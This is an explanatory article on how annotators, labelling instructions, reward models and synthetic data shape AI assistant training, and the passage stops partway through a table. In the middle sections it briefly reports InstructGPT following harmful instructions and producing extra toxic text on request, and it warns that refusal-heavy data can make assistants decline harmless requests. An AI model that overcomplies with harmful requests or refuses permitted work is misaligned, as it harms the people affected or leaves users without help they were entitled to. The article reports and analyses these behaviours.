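# Labelling instructions, annotators and model drafts in collecting training data for AI assistants

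## What assistant training data is and who produces it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because many web pages look like that. Post-training teaches it to answer. Part of the post-training data comes from annotators (also called labellers, raters or contractors), who write answers, judge them, correct them or set criteria for grading them. They work from labelling instructions, a document that describes what counts as a good answer.

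### One prompt, five kinds of data

A user might type, "My smoke alarm keeps chirping. How do I make it stop?" This text is the prompt, and an annotator can use it in several ways.

To produce a demonstration, the annotator reads the prompt and writes the answer the assistant ought to give. For the chirping alarm, the answer might say that a regular chirp usually means a weak battery, which the user should replace, and that if the noise continues, they should check the date on the back because the alarm may be too old. Demonstrations can be quite short. Those for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, averaged 38 tokens on prompts that annotators had written and 88 on prompts from customers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

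Demonstrations enter training through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce them token by token. For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the imitation loss is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and everything before that token. If the model gives the annotator's next word a probability of 0.9, that word adds 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model to bring the sum down. Every word of the demonstration counts as correct, including any mistake the annotator made, and the loss carries no information about what a bad answer looks like.

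A model might answer the same prompt with "Take the battery out and the noise will stop." In a rating task, the annotator sees the prompt with this one answer and scores it. OpenAI's annotators marked each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then answered yes-or-no questions, including whether it followed the instruction and whether it gave harmful advice. The battery answer follows the instruction tolerably well, but its advice is harmful. Developers seldom train on ratings directly. According to Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they commonly train on relative orderings and keep ratings as supplementary information. When they do train on ratings, a simple method is to pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

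That pair is a comparison, which annotators more often make directly by looking at two answers side by side and picking the better one. Most people will prefer "fit a new battery" to "take the battery out" at a glance. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert gives as a core reason why the method works. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle, though developers have often reduced the result to a plain winner before training. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the comparison records only that one was less wrong than the other.

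Comparisons train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The loss, known as the Bradley–Terry loss after the statisticians behind the underlying model of paired contests, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer. Say the reward model gives "fit a new battery" 1.5 and "take the battery out" 0.5. The gap is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The push on the scores also grows, since its size is one minus the probability: 0.27 when the order is right, 0.73 when it is wrong. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so the numbers have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues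 had to fix one by shifting the scale until human demonstrations averaged 0.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them in place of an annotator. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but replaces r with a constant times the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of an answer's probability.

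*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested learning from comparisons against learning by imitating demonstrations, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. When answers varied in quality by degree, as summaries do, the models trained on comparisons were clearly better at picking out the preferred answer. When answers simply passed or failed, such as code that either runs correctly or does not, the two methods differed little. Only three of the nine datasets had answers that varied by degree, and none consisted of assistant conversations. The result therefore supports using comparisons for open-ended advice like the smoke-alarm answer, but it does not measure the gain there.

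To produce an edit, the annotator corrects a draft, which is an answer the model has written. Given the draft "Take the battery out and the noise will stop", the annotator might keep the opening and add "then put a new one in straight away". The corrected text can serve as a demonstration, and the draft and edit together can serve as a comparison with the edit as the chosen answer, so one edit can be used in both losses.

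A rubric is a list of criteria. For this prompt, the annotator might write that the answer must tell the user to replace the battery, must mention that old alarms wear out, and must not leave the home without a working alarm. A human or model grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the tally becomes the reward, so an answer that meets two of three equally weighted criteria gets 0.67. The annotator who wrote the rubric doesn't have to see the answers graded with it.

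### The size of an early dataset

InstructGPT is a historical case by now, but OpenAI published its data in unusual detail. The training prompts divide as follows.

| Use in training | Prompts written by annotators | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (demonstrations) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model (rankings) | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning (no human labels) | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

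Annotators wrote less than the number of demonstrations suggests. They often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training items from it using different subsets of the examples.

The number of rankings understates the number of comparisons they contain. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, and a ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Across 33,207 prompts, that is roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties. These pairs are much less informative than the same number of separate judgements, because each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data and did worse on new cases) after one pass. They solved this by processing all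 the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses.

The whole collection is tiny compared with pretraining data, but it had a large effect. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the training had not just matched the models to one team's tastes.

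### Developer, vendor, annotator, reviewer

The developer is the company that trains the assistant. It may hire annotators itself, but it often buys their work from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a vendor. A reviewer, often a more experienced annotator, checks submissions before they count as finished.

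The developer gives the vendor money, instructions and prompts, and for comparisons also provides access to the model whose answers annotators will judge. The vendor uses these to create tasks. A reviewer accepts each annotator's finished work, corrects it or sends it back, and the work then goes to the developer in batches. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, batches arrive weekly over about six weeks. The early batches are largely for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. The developer sends back complaints and clarifications. At OpenAI, annotators could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

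Comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since models differ in their phrasing and errors. A batch is therefore less useful if it arrives after the developer has moved on to another model. Lambert notes that human-written demonstrations do not have this restriction.

Users also produce training data. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers trying out earlier versions, and OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. Many assistants now have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or occasionally show users two answers and ask them to choose one. Some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to evaluate models.

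### "Helpful, honest, harmless"

All of this depends on what "better" means. The most influential definition comes from Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words partly for being easy to remember. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely, and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely declines to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. They conceded that the criteria are ambiguous and conflict with one another, and that views of harm vary between cultures. They left responsibility for the definition to whoever deploys a system.

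OpenAI adopted the framework a few months later, but Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because honesty depends on whether an assistant's output matches what it "believes", and nobody could determine that from the model. An annotator can look up whether smoke alarms expire, but can't check whether the model was sincere in its answer.

### How much of the data people still produce

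People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations and ranked its answers. Since then, developers have handed much of this work to models, which can write, compare and grade answers. The data they produce is called synthetic data. The leading companies have not made public how far this shift has gone. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. He adds that many teams new to the field skip human comparisons altogether, and that buyers of human work now concentrate on prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

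Price is an obvious reason to use synthetic data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, so $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons on helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or synthetic comparisons. With budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data in every case. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. Combining the two kinds of data in a single run generally did worse than using the better kind alone.

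These figures help explain the temptation, but they don't settle the question. The $1.30 is based on the cost of crowd work in a 2022 project, and specialists cost more. A language model judged the results. It agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but that check covered only 50 answers per task. The synthetic curve also flattened within a few hundred dollars, apparently because it was limited by the quality of the generating model.

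*It's All Training* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which small models trained from scratch on synthetic text alone follow instructions without a separate fine-tuning or feedback stage. The results show that the method can work, but the largest model has only 13 billion parameters, with 1 billion active at a time, so they are no guide to what large developers do.

Those developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on, among other things, twelve questions about how they acquire training data, including who produces new human data, under what instructions and conditions, and where synthetic data comes from. The average score on these questions was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. Even a company that scored 100% might not have disclosed its proportion of human to synthetic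 data, since the index covers only the five largest sources of each.

A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. The documentation must cover the use of synthetic data, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. OpenAI has posted a short summary and Anthropic a more structured document, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2026). The trade publication PYMNTS found that neither identifies a specific dataset. Both list human-generated and synthetic data as general categories, which confirms that each company uses both but doesn't show how much.

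## Writing the labelling instructions

"Helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't tell an annotator what to do when one answer is more helpful and the other more honest. The labelling instructions have to settle such conflicts, so whoever writes them decides part of what the assistant learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT with their own preferences as well as their annotators', because they wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions about edge cases.

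### The parts of an instruction document

A complete set of instructions can be very short. In Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), the annotator reads a prompt and two chatbot responses, then marks on a slider which response is more helpful. Lambert defines "helpful" as whatever the annotator personally finds more useful. He gives two examples of unhelpful responses, one that promises to do the task without doing it and one that drifts into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. The slider runs from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better) and has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie must pick 4 or 5. An annotator who doesn't know the topic should do some light research or skip the task. The document also shows the date of its last update at the top, which serves as a basic version history.

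Lambert gives no order of priority because he has only one criterion. When there are two or more, annotators need to know which takes priority. Otherwise each of them will settle conflicts between the criteria in their own way, and the reward model will learn a mixture of their approaches.

The tie rule affects how much data reaches training. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark ties between answers of similar quality, and the researchers then discarded those pairs. Lambert's slider keeps every pair, including some where the choice is arbitrary. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons for public use. They told annotators who couldn't choose between two answers to lean slightly towards the shorter one, so each of these close calls gives the model a small push towards brevity.

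Rules about which tasks to skip also shape the data. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to skip prompts that were very unclear or that they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Wang and colleagues wrote eleven flags, any of which removes a task from rating. One flag covers requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and another covers requests for unsafe content, including a novelist's request about a hero who has to build a makeshift bomb. A developer who trained only on the resulting dataset would have almost no comparisons showing how to handle such requests well.

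A version history matters because instructions change while people are using them. OpenAI revised InstructGPT's instructions as the team changed the questions on the form and found confusing or inconsistent passages, but it missed some problems. In its published instructions for rating toxic text, OpenAI told annotators to score continuity (how naturally an output follows from the input) from 0 to 2, but the definition underneath gives meanings for scores of 1, 4 and 7. A later passage treats a 2 as the mark of a plausible continuation, though 2 is near the bottom of a scale of 1 to 7. Someone probably changed the scale in one place and forgot the others. With a dated copy of each version, a researcher could work out which scale annotators used for which labels.

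### InstructGPT's instructions, clause by clause

Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, and later projects, including Lambert's, borrowed from OpenAI's text. The excerpt begins with the ways a user can present a task. The user may state it directly ("Write a story about a wise frog"), imply it with examples, such as several film reviews labelled by sentiment followed by one without a label, or write the start of a text for the model to continue. The annotator then judges several outputs on three criteria.

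The labelling instructions define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task, and they explain this mostly through examples. The output should use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it wrongly, and not assume that "football" means the American game. If a user's instruction is too confusing, the model should ask for clarification. It should also avoid inventing context, such as claiming in a polite reply to a real email that the user is busy this week. In "an email to Socrates", however, it can make up whatever it needs.

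In OpenAI's labelling instructions, a truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary, for example, should use only what is in the source text. If the question is "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the answer "It's not totally clear" fails because it doesn't reject the false premise that she went to jail.

Harmlessness means not causing physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment or the institutions that people depend on. The examples include treating people with respect, not giving bad real-world advice, and not writing sexual or violent content "if it's not asked for". Because of that last condition, an annotator had no clear reason to mark down a violent story that the user had requested.

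Then come the trade-offs. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness. The annotator should prefer the more helpful output only if three conditions all hold:

1. It is much more helpful than the other output.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task does not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

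When two outputs are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, the annotator should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if the task doesn't make clear which one that is. In borderline cases, annotators should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Beyond that, they must use their best judgement.

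Suppose a user writes, "Plan a walk in Paris for my parents on Tuesday morning. They've never been." Output A gives a full route from the Eiffel Tower along the Seine to the Musée d'Orsay, then across the river to the Tuileries and the courtyard of the Louvre, with somewhere to sit at each stop. It wrongly says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. Output B gives the correct year, 1889, but otherwise says only that Paris has plenty to see on foot.

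Under the general rule, the annotator would choose B because it is more truthful. But A is much more helpful, its wrong date makes it only slightly less truthful, and a city walk is not high-stakes. All three conditions hold, so the annotator should choose A.

Now suppose A ends with a tour inside the Louvre, which closes on Tuesdays. A is still far more useful than B, but its mistake would send the parents to a closed museum. OpenAI didn't define "slightly" or "much", so two careful annotators could disagree about whether A is only "slightly" less truthful. If the annotator thinks the mistake is serious, the second condition fails and B should be rated higher. If the user had asked how far her father could safely walk after heart surgery, the third condition would fail, and a more truthful answer should be rated above a more helpful one even if the helpful one's error were small.

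If both outputs were full itineraries, the annotator would apply the clause on equally helpful outputs. If one gives the wrong date for the tower and the other says that visitors don't need to validate their Métro tickets, the second should rank lower because it could get the parents fined.

### Different priorities for training and evaluation

These priorities applied to the final evaluations. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They said that the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about, but that training for it would require difficult design decisions, particularly about refusals. Different applications carry different risks, so customers might need to adjust how readily a model refuses. A model trained to refuse might also start turning down innocent requests.

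Whether the instructions put helpfulness or harmlessness first affects the model most clearly when a request is harmful. A user asks for a cruel limerick about a neighbour, and the annotator compares a cruel limerick with a polite refusal. The annotator picks the limerick if helpfulness comes first and the refusal if harmlessness does, and the assistant learns to comply or decline accordingly. If the data contains many pairs where the refusal was chosen and too few harmless requests to balance them, the assistant may learn to decline too often.

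InstructGPT behaved much as the priorities in its labelling instructions would suggest. In most cases it followed the user's instruction even when doing so could cause real-world harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the labelling instructions.

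The order of priorities in the evaluation instructions did not affect the model's training, because those labels were used only for measurement, but it did change what the scores meant. Annotators marked down some answers that they would have rewarded during training. Anyone auditing such a project needs to see the instructions for both stages.

A much smaller instruction may also have affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI asked annotators to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged on simple questions. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed factors that might matter. The researchers suspected that annotators had been rewarding hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

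### Sparse and detailed instructions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the opposite approach at Anthropic, mostly letting annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They argued that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset that was checked and filtered more intensively. But when they picked out their most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

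They did not need to rank the two criteria because they split the work into separate tasks. In one, annotators asked the model for help and chose the better response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse one. No annotator had to weigh help against harm, but someone still had to do so when setting the proportions of the two kinds of training data. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, and only a mixture taught it both criteria.

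Other projects wrote long guidelines. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset collected from more than 13,000 volunteers. To keep quality consistent, the project gave each type of task its own list of dos and don'ts. Volunteers ranking answers had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, penalise missing warnings, and ignore both their personal beliefs and the length of the answer. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed scheme, in which annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Annotators then compared the two answers by overall helpfulness first, correctness second and clarity third, using length and complexity only to break ties. Under the guidelines, a gap of up to 1 point in helpfulness scores counts as "slightly better", 1 to 2 as "better",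 and 2 or more as "much better". This defines "much", which OpenAI's text did not, although a gap of exactly 1 or 2 fits two categories.

A specific rule can help labellers rank an answer that admits ignorance. Kilcher and colleagues' rule placed such an answer below a correct one and above an incorrect one. Bai and colleagues gave sparser instructions, and when they tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a fluent answer with subtle errors far above an honest "I don't know". The sparse instructions may not have caused this mistake. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, so it may have misjudged the answer because the material was unfamiliar.

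Agreement figures appear to favour detailed instructions.

| Project | Instructions | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Sparse | Researchers and annotators | About 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Detailed | Annotators who made the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Detailed | Annotators who made none of it | 77.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Very detailed | The three closest annotators on each task | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

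The table is poor evidence for that conclusion. The last figure is a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so it is on a different scale from the percentages. Wang and colleagues also collected three to five judgements per task, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded tasks where even those differed widely. They credit their high figure to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 or so comparisons behind their 63% were a poor sample. None of these projects had similar annotators judge the same answers under both sparse and detailed instructions, as a fair test would require.

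There is better evidence that instructions change what annotators pay attention to. Wang and colleagues asked annotators judging code to check whether it had enough comments. These annotators used words about length or detail in 38.0% of their written justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. The guidelines also limited justifications to one or two sentences. Justifications averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in the previous version of the dataset, which had no such limit.

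Annotators from different vendors used the rating scale differently, even with the same guidelines. Those from Scale AI mostly chose "better" rather than "slightly better", while those from Translated clustered around the middle of the scale. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or Translated's prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

Asking annotators whether they understand the instructions won't reveal such differences. All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, yet the project's annotators disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. In another survey, 81% of 270 respondents said the same about OpenAssistant's instructions.

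The interface also guides annotators, and it can contradict the written instructions. Kilcher and colleagues told volunteers to keep their answers concise, but put a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer messages. They observed that models trained on the data behaved largely as the guidelines described, but they had no model trained on less guided data for comparison, so the result can't show how much the guidelines contributed.

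Sparse instructions are suited to finding out what people prefer. A developer who already has a policy and wants annotators to apply it has to write the policy down.

### Wording the questions

Survey researchers have studied for decades how the wording of a question affects the answer. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) applies this research to labelling. Much like a survey respondent, an annotator has to understand the question, retrieve the relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the available options, and can go wrong at any of these steps.

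One experiment compared five designs for a labelling form. Depending on the design, annotators marked between 52% and 59% of items as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. Models trained on the labels differed less, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on positive and negative cases) ranging from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. These judgements are simpler than comparing two long answers, so the effect may be a different size in assistant data.

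Ambiguous terms are the most obvious problem. Early in the InstructGPT project, annotators had to decide whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. For example, a toxic sentence does harm in a chatbot but could be useful for training a toxicity detector. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions on the screen, not behind a link or in text that appears only when the cursor hovers over a word. They also recommend consistent scales and a reading level no higher than the tenth grade, which American pupils reach at about 15.

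A double-barrelled question asks about two things but allows only one answer. Bai and colleagues asked annotators to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. In the Paris example, A is more helpful and B is more honest, so the developer couldn't tell from an annotator's choice which quality had decided it. The developer can ask about each quality separately, or keep the single question and tell annotators which quality takes priority.

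Leading questions suggest their own answers. "How harmful is this advice?" implies that the advice does some harm, while "Would following this advice put anyone at risk?" can easily be answered "no".

Even a well-worded question can get different answers depending on what came before it. After a run of terrible answers, a mediocre one may look good by contrast, or the annotator may keep marking harshly. Tiredness also lowers quality towards the end of a session. Eckman and colleagues recommend giving each annotator the items in a different random order, so that these effects don't fall on the same items every time, though they still occur. In comparisons, the developer should also vary which answer appears first. Wang and colleagues checked for a preference for one position and found almost none, with an average of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

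The last recommendation is to pretest the form and the instructions on a few annotators before the main work begins. A pilot might have caught the clashing scales in OpenAI's toxicity instructions and a slip in the HelpSteer3 guidelines. The slip is in an example about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, which is meant to teach annotators to weigh the seriousness of mistakes instead of counting them. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. The explanation attributes both mistake counts to Response 1. Most readers will work out what it means, but a pilot takes little work compared with relabelling thousands of answers. Disagreements during the main work can then guide further revisions.

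### Published behaviour documents

Some developers publish long documents describing how their assistants should behave. These documents cover many of the same topics as labelling instructions, including what to do when principles conflict, but they aren't always written for annotators.

OpenAI intended its Model Spec for people first. When it released the first version in May 2024, OpenAI said that researchers and "AI trainers" working on human feedback would use the document as guidelines, and that the company would explore how far models could learn from it directly. OpenAI's more recent *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should obey a chain of command that includes the Spec and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

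The preamble is an exception because it sets out OpenAI's own goals, such as preventing serious harm and maintaining its licence to operate, and OpenAI says it is not a direct instruction to the model. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, for example, but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. An annotator who graded answers against the preamble could therefore reward behaviour that OpenAI doesn't want.

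People also help to write and test the rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. The group wasn't representative, but its feedback led to some changes. OpenAI also created prompts to test whether models follow each principle, using both model generation and expert human review.

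In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI noted that part of the rise was to be expected because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. These statements show that the Spec guides models and that people review it, but not whether today's annotators work from the Spec itself or from separate instructions based on it.

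Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for its model, Claude. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers that reflect the constitution's principles. When it generates this data, Claude does the annotator's work, with the constitution as its labelling instructions.

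## Instructions for factual answers

OpenAI's evaluation instructions ranked truthfulness above helpfulness. Such a rule only works if annotators can tell which answer is true, so they also need instructions on what to look up, where to look, and what to do with a claim that nobody can confirm.

### From "be truthful" to a procedure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an AI system that fact-checks sentences in steps. The system splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for reputable evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons from them, and rates each claim and then the whole sentence. An annotator can follow the same steps. The study's human raters chose from five labels: accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, and "doesn't require attribution". They could also say they couldn't confidently assess a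 sentence, though the researchers asked them to avoid this.

Suppose a user asks, "Why can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" The model drafts this answer: "You can see it because it is so long. It stretches for more than 20,000 kilometres, and most of the sections that tourists visit date from the Ming dynasty. About 400,000 people died building it. It is one of the most impressive things humans have ever made."

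| Claim | What the annotator finds | Label | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can see the wall from the Moon | NASA says you can't | Inaccurate | 2 |
| It is more than 20,000 km long | A Chinese government survey gives about 21,200 km for all the walls together | Accurate | 2 |
| Most sections that tourists visit are Ming | An encyclopaedia confirms it | Accurate | 1 |
| About 400,000 people died building it | Many travel sites repeat the figure, but none gives a source | Unsupported | 5 |
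| It is among the most impressive things humans have made | This is an opinion, so there is nothing to search for | Doesn't require attribution | 0 |

Reading and splitting the answer takes another minute and rewriting it takes about three, for a total of 14 minutes on fewer than 50 words. These times are illustrative, but ten minutes is realistic for checking three factual sentences. Jain and colleagues' raters averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, or 2.4 minutes each. On a harder set they managed 14.2 an hour, or 4.2 minutes each, even though most of them had some AI help. At those speeds, three sentences would take between 7 and 13 minutes.

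Few projects have the resources to check every sentence of a long answer, so the instructions should list what to check first. Names, numbers, dates, quotations and anything the user might act on are sensible priorities.

The annotator also has to judge the source. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that a quotation could be genuine and still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. For example, twenty travel sites that copied a death toll from each other are no better evidence for it than one site.

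The corrected answer might begin, "You can't. The wall is very long but only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from that distance." The width is a new claim, so the annotator has to check that too. They can delete the death toll or write that many people died but there is no reliable count. They should express doubt only about the number, or the model may learn to hedge about everything, as InstructGPT did about the cannonball.

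When a question rests on a false premise, instructions can require the answer to reject it outright in the first sentence, because models often fail to do this. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when models correct a user's false statement, they mix agreement with disagreement in ways that hide the correction. Models also object less often when the user asks for information than when the user asks them to verify the statement, and less often when the user attributes it to a textbook than to a friend. The people writing prompts can therefore include some false premises attributed to an authority.

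### Supplied texts and open questions

When the user supplies a text and asks for a summary, the annotator has to check the answer against that text rather than against facts about the world.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators separate questions about factuality and consistency. For factuality, annotators had to use Wikipedia or Google to decide whether a response was incorrect, regardless of what the request said. For consistency, they had to decide whether the response misrepresented or changed information in the request.

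A summary can be true without being faithful to the text the user supplied, and vice versa. Suppose the user supplies an article that gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 9,000 kilometres. A summary that repeats this misleading figure is faithful to the article, while one that gives 20,000 is true but unfaithful. The instructions have to specify whether truth or faithfulness decides the label for each type of task. They also need a rule for mistakes in the supplied text. For example, the summary could attribute the figure to the article, and the assistant could point out the problem separately.

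Annotators' judgement of one quality can affect their judgement of another, even when they are asked about each separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a true statement false. The researchers suspected that annotators formed an overall opinion first and then saw errors that fitted it. They suggested precise instructions, several examples and better-trained annotators. Showing annotators one target sentence at a time, as Jain and colleagues did, may also help.

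### Rules about sources

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public NVIDIA dataset for which annotators wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer. Other annotators then used the feedback to edit the answer. The researchers encouraged the feedback writers to check facts online where necessary but banned them from using language models. Wang and colleagues set the same rule for the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference.

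Their criticisms of datasets labelled by GPT-4 suggest why annotators shouldn't use chatbots. Such a dataset can't be more accurate than the model, GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, and OpenAI's terms limit some commercial uses of the data. An annotator who pastes an answer into a chatbot brings in the same problems, but the developer will think it has bought an independent human judgement. A ban on chatbots has become harder to apply now that search engines put model-written summaries above their results, so the instructions should say whether annotators may rely on these summaries.

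Other projects have listed which websites workers may and may not use. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet that the vendor Surge AI reportedly created for gig workers helping to train Claude. It listed more than 120 sites as approved, including Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health, and more than 50 as banned, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

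The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until the news site Business Insider alerted Surge, which quickly took it offline. Anthropic told Business Insider that it did not know about the list, which its vendor had reportedly drawn up independently. Tom's Guide gives no explanation from Surge for barring the sites, but guesses that they posed licensing or copyright problems.

That guess is plausible, since few people would bar Stanford and Wiley for being unreliable. But a list drawn up for legal reasons can make answers less accurate. An annotator checking a claim about a clinical trial might find the original article on Wiley's site but have to rely on someone else's summary of it. If a developer needs such a list, the instructions should explain that it covers which sites annotators are permitted to use, and that they still have to judge whether a page is reliable. Anthropic's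 reply also shows that a developer may not know which source rules its annotators are following.

### Why annotators still miss errors

Hosking and colleagues asked annotators to look facts up, but the annotators still missed most of the errors. In the first of two experiments, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten types of error, and a different group gave each response an overall score. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. A developer that collects only overall scores will therefore get a weak signal about accuracy.

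In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
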